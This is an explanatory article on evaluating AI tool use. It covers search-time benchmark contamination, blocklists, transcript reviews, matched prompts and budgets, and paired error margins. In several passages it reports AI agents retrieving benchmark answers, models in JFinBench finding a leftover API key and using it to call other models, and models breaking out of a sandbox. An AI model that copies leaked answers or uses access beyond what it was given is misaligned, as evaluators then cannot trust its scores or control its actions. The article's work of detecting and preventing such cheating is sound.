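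Automatic labels need checking by hand. In Murphy's audit, the first language model discarded 897 search results as leaks, but the second classified 577 of those as harmless. In a separate case, the first model mislabelled a general page about June weather in Dijon as a report on a particular month.

Very few tests where Python was the only tool have directly counted retrieval. JFinBench, a finance benchmark, reports separate shares for look-ups and calculations, but most studies report at most the number of calls or the share of questions that involved a call. The share of the typical Python gain that comes from stored data is therefore unknown. That share should be close to zero on newly generated puzzles and contest mathematics, where no package contains the answers. It could be substantial on questions about chemical properties, populations or company accounts, depending on what the evaluator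 installed.

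## When the tools lead to the benchmark's own answers

A model with a search tool can also retrieve the test itself. Benchmark developers often publish their questions and answers so that others can run the same test, and people then copy them to dataset sites, flashcard collections and forums. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Search-time contamination occurs when a search during the test returns material from the test that gives clues to an answer.

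It differs from two more familiar ways of knowing an answer. Suppose an exam question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis:

- If the question and its answer were in the model's training data, the model may recall the answer. This is training-data contamination and, like other memorisation, it can raise both scores.
- If the model searches the web and finds a guideline about the disease, it still has to apply the guideline to this patient. This is ordinary look-up, which many tests allow.
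- If the model finds a page with this exact question and its answer, it only has to copy. The text-only condition offers no such page, so any benefit goes straight into the tool gain.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that when a model finds answers during a test, this contaminates that run, not the benchmark itself. The same questions can be clean for a model without network access and contaminated for one with a search engine. A benchmark's developers therefore can't rule the problem out for everyone who uses it.

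*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for each of 513 questions from MMLU, an old multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and checked the snippets from the top five results. For 13.8% of the questions, the snippets contained much of the question's wording and the text of the correct answer. Some of these matches may be harmless, because a page that lists all the options includes the correct one without necessarily marking it.

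### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured what an agent actually retrieved. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent that searches and reads web pages in a ReAct loop, on six sets of mostly medical questions. They distinguished three levels of leakage and built a detector for each:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that often hosts exam questions. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns and doesn't look at the pages.
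- **Question context:** a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer:** the page contains both the question and its answer. The detector is a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has to find long verbatim stretches of the question paired with the correct answer. A similar question about a different patient doesn't count, and neither does general medical knowledge.

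The table shows the share of questions on which each kind of leakage occurred at least once, calculated from the published counts. One question can appear in several columns.

| Test | Metadata (%) | Question context (%) | Explicit answer (%) | Score on all questions (%) | Score where the answer leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.5 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 87.3 | 94.9 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.8 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 94.9 | 97.6 |
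| Medbullets | 31.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 88.9 |
| MedQA | 31.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 biology and chemistry questions | 48.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 100.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 73.9 |

The metadata column probably overstates the problem. The address patterns include common words such as "question" and "test", as well as everything on the code-sharing site GitHub, so many of the matches may be unrelated to the benchmark.

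The explicit-answer column is more reliable. Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the cases flagged on MedQA. On part of Medbullets, the detector found 83% of the leaks that people had found, though that figure is based on at most a dozen cases.

MedMCQA leaked far more than the others. It dates from 2022 and draws on Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites reproduce. The two tests with the lowest rates of explicit leakage both date from 2025.

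Finding the question without the answer didn't reliably help. On the 115 MedMCQA questions where the agent found the question but no answer leaked, it scored only 61.7%, perhaps because it searched longest on questions it found hard. When an answer did leak on MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was right 19% of the time before the leak and 79% one step later. The first figure is somewhat too low because Wang and colleagues counted steps with no working answer as wrong. The second is lowered by some websites listing the options in a different order, which can briefly mislead the agent.

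### How far a leak can move a score

Let $\ell$ be the share of questions on which the model retrieves the answer. Let $a_1$ be its accuracy on those questions, and $a_0$ the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. The leak inflates the score by

$$\ell\,(a_1 - a_0) \le \ell\,(1 - a_0) \le \ell$$

A leak on 3% of questions can raise a model's score by at most 3 points, or at most 1.5 if the model would have answered half of those questions correctly anyway.

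Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that the inflation is "up to 4%". That figure seems to come from the exam subset, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those without metadata leakage. But only three of the 149 questions exposed the answer, so copied answers could have added at most 2.0 points. Excluding those three questions lowers the score by 1.5 points.

The 4-point figure also assumes that questions with and without metadata leakage are equally hard. The same subtraction on MedMCQA gives −2.9 points, which would mean leakage lowered the score on the test where it was most common.

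A better estimate for MedMCQA starts from the 24.3% of questions with a leaked answer. If the agent would otherwise have scored 84.9% on them, as it did on the rest, the leaks added 2.4 points. If it would have scored 72.5%, its overall result with search turned off, they added 5.4 points. Search raised the agent's score by 14.9 points, so leaks would account for between 16% and 37% of the gain. Their share could be higher if the leaked questions were harder than average.

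A high leakage rate doesn't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have added more than two or three points.

Small leaks matter more when the gain from tools is small. A 2% leak could in principle account for 2 of the 5.5 points that Claude Mythos 5 gained from tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

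### Testing the effect by blocking a site

Comparing leaked questions with other questions can mislead, because one group may be easier. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning the same questions with the source blocked. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity in 2025 and flagged a question when the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1% from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% from GPQA (graduate-level science).

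Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 points. Those questions make up 3.4% of the exam, so the overall score fell by only about half a point. Access to search, however, roughly tripled one agent's exam score. Copies on Hugging Face therefore explain very little of the gain from search.

Other sites probably leaked answers too. Restricting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered scores further on the exam and on SimpleQA, though this may have been because it excluded useful newer pages as well as copies of the benchmarks on other sites. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspected that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, so newer tools may well behave differently.

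### What the logs of agents show

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. Overall scores don't show how an agent reached its answers, so they had a language model search the logs for shortcuts and errors. Their main log analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks.

On AssistantBench, which sets practical research tasks on the web, researchers found eight cases where an agent came across the official answer in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. They describe this as agents searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but the published examples are less clear-cut. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the dataset through an ordinary search on the question's subject, recognised it as a benchmark, and kept looking for a real answer. In another, GPT-4.1 found an answer and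 didn't use it. Agents were therefore exposed to answers in all eight cases, but may have copied them in fewer.

The search may also have missed cases. The researchers' hand checks covered other kinds of behaviour and measured only how many flagged cases were correct.

The logs showed another leak, which required no search. One harness for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, included real test cases among the worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

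Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched their own logs in a similar way. Hamin and Edelman reported in 2025 that models had succeeded by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

### Regrading Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Anthropic revised the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its check for leaked answers. In a configuration where one copy of the model delegates searches to others, the new check flagged 11 "unintended solutions" among 1,266 questions. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

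Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Rerunning the questions gives a fairer figure because it estimates $a_0$, here as 8 out of 11, whereas marking them all wrong assumes it is zero. But a rerun takes more compute, and for a single-agent configuration Anthropic just marked three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

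Anthropic also regraded the same model's result on Humanity's Last Exam. In the original grading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript from the run with tools and flagged possible leaks, people reviewed the flagged cases, and confirmed leaks counted as wrong. An improved check later found three more, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The change is tiny, but the first check had missed cases on both benchmarks. A developer that checks less carefully will tend to report a higher score.

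### Blocklists and transcript reviews

The exam run also used a blocklist, which stops the model from opening certain web addresses. Anthropic's list has 27 patterns, ranging from whole dataset and homework sites to single news articles and one social media post. Such a list soon goes out of date because new copies keep appearing. Blocking a whole site also removes its legitimate pages, so a strict list can lower the score for reasons unrelated to leakage.

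Developers sometimes restrict access to the dataset or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps others recognise and exclude the dataset. Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other people had uploaded, some with the string removed.

Because blocklists miss things, some evaluators also review what the agent did. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) combined a blocklist with an AI judge that inspected the files and tool calls from all 60 of its runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, using several models as reviewers, and telling them the intended solution. It also suggests stating the rules clearly in the prompt, though Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a safeguard, since instructions work only if the model obeys them.

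A review needs a full transcript, but commercial research agents often provide only a final report and a list of web addresses. Even a full transcript may not show whether the model used an answer it saw. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes testing this by supplying the correct answer in some runs and a matched incorrect answer in others. If only the correct answer raises the score, the gain comes from the answer rather than the extra text around it.

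### Private questions and closed networks

Keeping the questions private stops people from posting copies, unless someone leaks them. The questions can still become public through testing, because an agent may type them into a search engine and researchers may later publish the logs. Keeping the questions private also doesn't hide the material they came from. Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources, leaked no answers on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, Wang and colleagues report leakage on 78% of questions in one part of their paper and 65 out of 100 in another.

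New questions leave less time for copies of their answers to spread. LiveBrowseComp uses only facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models with tools scored about 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, although human testers solved a similar share of both. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. Much of the drop is therefore probably because models could no longer use memorised answers, which had helped them on BrowseComp with or without a search tool.

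Cutting off network access stops models from finding answers online, but it also removes legitimate uses. In CAISI's tests, models mostly used the internet to install software. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline, while its security tests allow software installation and access to a short list of approved sites. For a test of Python on exam questions, the evaluator can install the packages beforehand and lose little by going offline. Sandboxes can also fail. Angulo and colleagues note that models broke out of theirs in a July 2026 security test.

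## What a fair comparison has to hold constant

A test with no leaked answers can still be misleading about how much tools help. If the run with tools also has a better prompt, more time or an extra attempt, the gap between the scores with and without tools includes the effect of those advantages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to address this problem systematically.

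### The 2023 comparison

By 2023, researchers had proposed many methods for getting a model to use a tool, and their papers usually reported gains. Jacovi and colleagues found five common faults in how such papers compared methods:

1. Some changed the method and the tool together, so a better search engine could look like a better method.
2. Some made the text-only baseline follow the tool method's format, even if the model had a better way to answer without tools.
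3. Many tested only one model.
4. Many used one prompt with one set of worked examples.
5. Most ignored the extra computation that the tools required.

They designed their own study to avoid all five problems. It compared five tool methods with three ways of answering without tools, across four models and four datasets. Every tool method had the same Google search or the same calculator. The researchers wrote 184 new worked examples, because models had probably seen the usual ones in training, and ran each combination with three, five and seven examples in the prompt. They ran 342 experiments, each with 250 or 500 answers.

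A text-only method outperformed the tool methods in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, including all four models on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and on DROP (numerical questions about a passage). A tool method did best with three of the four models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue (multi-step factual questions).

In six of those ten cases, the winner was a text-only method whose prompt contained worked examples with tool calls. The harness never ran the model's own calls, so the model had to fill in the results itself. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning won the other four. A study with only one of these baselines could easily have made tools look better than they were.

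The tools also gave no consistent benefit on questions with larger numbers or more obscure subjects. Python did help more with large numbers on GSM-Hard, but there the model wrote one program for the whole problem. The models here had to insert calculator calls into their prose, and most of their mistakes followed a badly formed call.

These models had learned to use each tool from at most seven examples. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) suggested that training models to use tools was more promising, and developers now do this routinely. The finding that tools rarely help is therefore out of date, but newer studies still have some of the five faults. Ignoring the last one can be expensive, since some of the methods cost up to ten times as much as answering without tools.

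### The same questions and the same prompt

Both conditions need the same questions, including any images, and the same grading rules. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) tested models on Japanese finance exams in *JFinBench*. In an early version of the tool condition, they accidentally left out the image for an inheritance-tax question. They also left an API key in the sandbox, which gave access to other language models online.

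Two of the models found the key and used it. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 59 calls, some of which prompted another model to solve the problem. The tool gain on that question would have been the difference between one model that could see the image and several models working together to make up for the missing image. Sugiura and colleagues fixed the setup and excluded these runs from their results.

Missing answers need the same treatment with and without tools. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,116 questions about laboratory images and counted every refusal as wrong. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions. If a model refuses less often when it has tools, its score will rise even if it is no better at science, so it helps to report refusals separately.

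The prompts can't be identical, because one of them has to describe the tool. The simplest approach is to write one prompt for both conditions and add only the tool description to one of them. Zhang and colleagues' calculator experiment changed more than that, because its tool prompt also discouraged written working. However, a prompt that suits a model with tools may not suit the same model without them, which is the second fault on Jacovi's list. An evaluator can run the text-only condition twice, once with the matching prompt to isolate the tool's effect and once with the best text-only prompt available to avoid understating what the model can do without the tool.

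Worked examples can matter more than anything else in the prompt. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, expanded the 2024 study of how brittle ReAct prompts are. In the household game AlfWorld, the original prompt includes two solved examples of the same kind of task as the one the model has to do. The researchers varied the thoughts and the examples separately:

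| Model | Standard ReAct (%) | All thoughts at the start (%) | Uninformative thoughts (%) | Examples of a different task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Both OpenAI models did better when all the thoughts came before the first action. They did no worse when the thoughts in the examples were filler, such as advice to take a deep breath, but Claude Opus did. Claude Opus also scored 6.6 points lower when the thoughts came first, but that is only four tasks out of 60 and could be chance. All three models did much worse when the examples showed a different household task, even though the rules of the game and most of the actions stayed the same.

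When only the tool prompt contains examples similar to the test questions, the comparison partly measures the effect of those examples. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using the same examples in both conditions. The effect is probably weaker in current models, which usually don't need worked examples.

### Matching the budget

It isn't obvious what an equal budget would be. A limit on tokens favours the tool condition, because the interpreter's work costs no tokens. A limit on money counts against long tool sessions, because the model has to reread its growing context at every turn. A limit on time depends on how fast the servers are. Instead of choosing one limit, an evaluator can report the gain at several budgets $B$:

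$$G(B) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{tools}}(B) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{text-only}}(B)$$

On JFinBench, models could write up to 131,072 tokens in one reply without tools, and had up to six hours per question with them. Without tools, five of the 12 models sometimes ran out of tokens before they answered, and four of those five had the largest tool gains in the study. Some of that gain may come from having room to finish their answers. Those four were also among the weakest models without tools and so had the most to look up, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

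More reasoning can raise a score by as much as a tool does. Without tools, Kimi K3 scored 72.5% on JFinBench at its lowest effort setting and 79.9% at its highest. GPT-6 Astra's score rose only from 92.1% to 93.6%, at about five and a half times the cost.

An unrecorded difference in effort between runs can distort the measured gain from tools. SEE reports that tools raised GPT-5.5 from 461 correct answers to 546, a gain of 7.6 points, but the surviving records don't show whether both runs used the same effort. Using another saved set of the model's answers as the baseline, with 477 correct, would reduce the gain to 6.2 points.

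*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at many budgets. Its 341 tasks require mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The results show how a budget can affect a comparison, though the tasks aren't question answering. Each model could spend up to $200 per task, and when a conversation became too long for the model, the harness summarised it and carried on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 tasks before its first summary and 180 by the end. Claude Fable 5 solved 181, all before any summary. Stopping the test at the first summary would have put Fable far ahead, but with the full budget the two models were almost level.

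Arnal and colleagues also separated the tools from the rest of the agent loop. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a proof in a single reply, it solved 6 of 230 tasks, compared with 163 in the full loop. That gap combines the effects of tools, feedback, revision and a much larger budget. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, the researchers kept the loop and the $200 limit but removed the two tools that check proofs:

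| Tools available to GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved out of 72 |
|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 |
| No scratchpad for testing code | 45 |
| No full build of the proof | 39 |
| Neither | 4 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to check proofs. Removing one checker at a time would have hidden this, because the model could use the other one. The equivalent test for Python would remove only the interpreter and keep the loop, the turns and the budget, which would be cleaner than using a dummy calculator.

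### Matching the number of attempts

The model should submit the same number of final answers for grading in both conditions. If it submits three answers and gets credit for the best one, it has had three attempts. Fixing code after seeing an error message doesn't count as a new attempt, because this is part of what the tool offers.

Extra attempts don't always help much. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on the same 72 proofs, and on 69 of them each model got the same result in all three runs. Counting a proof as solved if any run succeeded added only one proof to the total from each model's best single run. Extra attempts probably add more on ordinary questions, where a model often can't check its own answer.

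Trying more setups for one condition and reporting the best score is a less obvious way of giving that condition extra attempts. If an evaluator tries three harnesses with tools and one without, then reports the highest tool score, luck will tend to inflate the measured gain from tools.

### One common loop or each developer's own tools

When models run in a common harness, like the one Naik and colleagues used, differences in their scores should come only from the models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *UniACE*. They moved seven agent benchmarks into one harness, kept each benchmark's own rules for success, and compared the results with scores from the original harnesses.

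Some scores rose a lot and others fell a lot. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 36.7% to 63.3% on database tasks, apparently because the original harness had often failed to read its commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on customer-service tasks for an online shop. On an earlier version of those shop tasks, two models swapped places:

| Model | Original harness (%) | Common harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
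| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an older and generally weaker model, so it is unlikely to be almost twice as good at this work. The common harness probably suited it better, so using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

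The comparison with the original scores isn't very well controlled either, because Zhu and colleagues changed the prompts and tool formats along with the loop. They also state a limit of 20 steps per agent but report averages as high as 34.6, so it's unclear how the limit worked.

The alternative is to test each model with its developer's own tools. This is closer to what customers use, and it doesn't penalise a model for an unfamiliar format. But a model can then score higher because its harness is better, even if the model itself is not.

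AutoformBench tested Claude Opus 5 in the common loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming, with the same spending limit and grader. The model solved 211 of the 341 tasks in the common loop and 218 in Claude Code. In 18 of the 20 tasks that only Claude Code solved, the model took the same mathematical approach in both harnesses, but the common loop stopped before finishing. Claude Code's small advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from not stopping early. A normal installation of Claude Code might differ more from the common loop, because Arnal and colleagues switched off its web access, command line and ability to delegate work.

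SEE tested 11 models with tools, using each developer's own. Ten had web search and a code interpreter, and Gemini 4 Argon had only search. Every model scored higher with tools, with gains ranging from 0.1 points for GPT-6 Astra to 8.9 for Qwen3.8 Flash. The models had no common budget, and some used a different interface for the run without tools.

No model had code execution without search, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their settings "do not establish an isolated code-only condition". They did use a language model and expert reviewers to identify what the tools contributed. Of the 706 corrected answers they could credit to a particular use of tools, 48.2% came from finding facts, 37.3% from analysing images with code, 10.5% from cross-checking and 4.1% from calculation. These shares give a rough idea of what code contributed, but a model without search might have used code differently.

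To measure tool gain, it matters most that each model runs in the same harness with and without code execution, whichever harness that is. It is better to compare models both in a common harness and in their developers' own, because a lead that appears in only one may come from the harness rather than the model.

### Whether tools change the ranking

JFinBench, published in November 2026, is the best recent example of both comparisons. It has 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Sugiura and colleagues tested 12 models without tools, then gave them a command line and web access. The researchers used two common harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and each developer's own harness where they could. Each score is the average of three runs.

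| Model | No tools (%) | Terminus-2 (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Developer's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 81.8 |
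| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 | not tested |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Sugiura and colleagues use each model's best harness for their main results. By that measure every model gained, from 0.6 points for Claude Fable 5 to 29.9 for GLM 5.3 Flash. The order of the models changed only a little. Spearman's rank correlation measures this with the difference $d_i$ between each model's two ranks:

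$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here $n$ is 12 and the squared differences in rank add up to 38, so $\rho$ is 0.87. GLM 5.3 Flash rose from 11th place to 7th, which contributes 16 of the 38.

The gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) shrank from 12.4 points without tools to 4.4 with them. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 95.8% to 83.4%. With tools, GPT-6 Astra led Kimi by 97.3% to 92.9%. The gap shrank partly because the leaders had little room to improve. Tools recovered about 57% of the marks Kimi had lost and 58% of those Astra had lost, so by that measure they helped the two models about equally.

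Choosing the best harness for each model doesn't change the overall results much. If all 12 models use Terminus-2, the gap is 5.2 points and the rank correlation is 0.83. The choice matters much more for individual models. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.6 points in Terminus-2 but lost 3.9 in Claude Code, its own developer's harness, which put it behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.6 gained 15.6 points in mini-SWE-agent and lost 15.2 in Kimi Code. A study that used only one harness could have concluded either that tools help these two models or that they hurt them, depending on the harness.

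These gains mostly come from finding information. Sugiura and colleagues labelled the tool use of four models in one Terminus-2 run and found that the models looked something up on the web in 56% to 66% of tasks but ran a calculation in only 9% to 28%. Without tools, missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure, and calculation errors were rare. On one accounting question, Claude Fable 5 failed all three times without tools because it relied on rules that had changed in March 2026. With tools, it found the current rules and answered correctly all three times. Python without a network connection would not have helped with that question, and would presumably have produced much smaller gains overall.

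Sugiura and colleagues think the ranking stayed similar because a model's own knowledge helps it choose what to look up and how to apply it. That is plausible, but models with more knowledge also tend to be better at reasoning and using tools, and a rank correlation can't separate these explanations.

### When training makes the text-only score too low

Training can also make the comparison unfair before the test begins, by putting a model at a disadvantage in one condition. Bai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use Python, then tested it without running any code. Its pass@k scores fell significantly on all four sets of competition problems.

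This isn't surprising given how the model was trained. More than 85% of its answers contained code soon after training began, and nearly all did by the end. The training rewarded answers reached with a working interpreter, so it did little to keep the model practising long calculations in text.

For such a model, the usual tool gain overstates what the interpreter adds. Let $T_{\text{tool}}$ and $T_{\text{text}}$ be its two scores, and let $R$ be the text-only score of a sibling model with the same amount of training in text reasoning. Then

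$$T_{\text{tool}} - T_{\text{text}} = (T_{\text{tool}} - R) + (R - T_{\text{text}})$$

Suppose the model scores 50% with Python and 25% without it, while its sibling, which learned to work in text, scores 40% without Python. Python raises the first model's score by 25 points, but that puts it only 10 points ahead of its sibling. The other 15 points reflect a skill at working in text that the first model either lost or never developed.

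Bai and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. With code, their model averaged about 52% on five mathematics benchmarks, while the best text-only model of similar size in their main comparison averaged 39%. The lead of about 13 points is only a rough estimate of the first bracket, because different teams trained the two models with different data and methods.

The problem is probably smaller in leading commercial models, whose developers train them for long reasoning in text as well as for tools. Outside evaluators can't test this properly because they have no sibling model to compare with. They can at least tell the model clearly that it has no tools, and count how many text-only answers contain code that seems meant to be run.

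Whether a low text-only score needs correcting depends on what the reader wants to know. For someone who plans to use the model without an interpreter, $T_{\text{text}}$ is the relevant score, whatever the reason it is low.

### How precise the gain is

A tool gain has a margin of error even if everything else matches. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in both conditions, with these results:

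| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in text** | 300 | 40 |
| **Wrong in text** | 70 | 90 |

The model gets 340 right in text (68%) and 370 right with tools (74%), so the gain is 6 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{500} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{500}} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

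But both scores come from the same questions, and the 390 questions with the same result in both conditions contribute nothing to the gap. A paired calculation uses this. With $b$ questions right only with tools and $c$ right only in text, the margin is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{500}\sqrt{110 - 1.8} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

The likely range for the gain is then about 2 to 10 points instead of 0.4 to 11.6. This requires no extra testing, but it does require the results for each question.

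The paired table also shows 40 losses that can't be seen in the net gain. With code execution, the model correctly answered 44% of the questions it had missed in text, but it missed 12% of those it had answered correctly. The second figure matters more to anyone who uses the model mainly for easy questions.

We can't attribute all 40 losses to the tool, because a model often changes some of its answers when it is run on the same test twice. Across SEE's 11 models, 1,150 answers went from wrong to right with tools and 681 went from right to wrong. Han and colleagues found that tools played a substantial part in 708 of the corrections and 250 of the losses. The remaining 442 corrections and 431 losses almost cancel out, as we would expect from random variation.

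GPT-6 Astra's gain on SEE was near zero, but a similar number of its answers changed, with 53 corrections and 52 losses when it had tools. The paired margin is 1.8 points, compared with 4.1 if we treat the runs as independent, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. The reviewers credited tools with 42 of the corrections and blamed them for 20 of the losses, leaving 11 corrections and 32 losses that they did not attribute to tools. That imbalance is probably not due to chance. The interfaces may have differed, or the reviewers may have been quicker to credit tools than to blame them.

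By the same formula, Claude Code's lead over the common loop on AutoformBench is 2.1 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Repeated runs help to separate the effect of the tool from ordinary variation. The evaluator averages each question's score over the runs in each condition, takes the difference $d_i$, and calculates the margin from the standard deviation $s_d$ of those differences:

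$$\text{margin} = 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This also works for questions with partial credit, but it assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. The 321 questions in JFinBench come from 267 exam problems, and a model may lose several marks by misinterpreting one problem. In such cases it is safer to average the scores within each problem first and use the number of problems as $n$.

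### What to report

A reader can judge a tool gain if the report states:

- the exact tools, installed packages, files and network access, and any measures against leaked answers;
- both prompts in full, including worked examples;
- the harness and its version in each condition, and the scores from any other harness the evaluator tried;
- the effort setting and the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, along with what the model actually used;
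- the number of attempts and how they produced the final score;
- how often the model called each tool, and how many questions it left unanswered in each condition;
- the number of questions right in both conditions, only in text, only with tools and in neither, with a paired margin of error.
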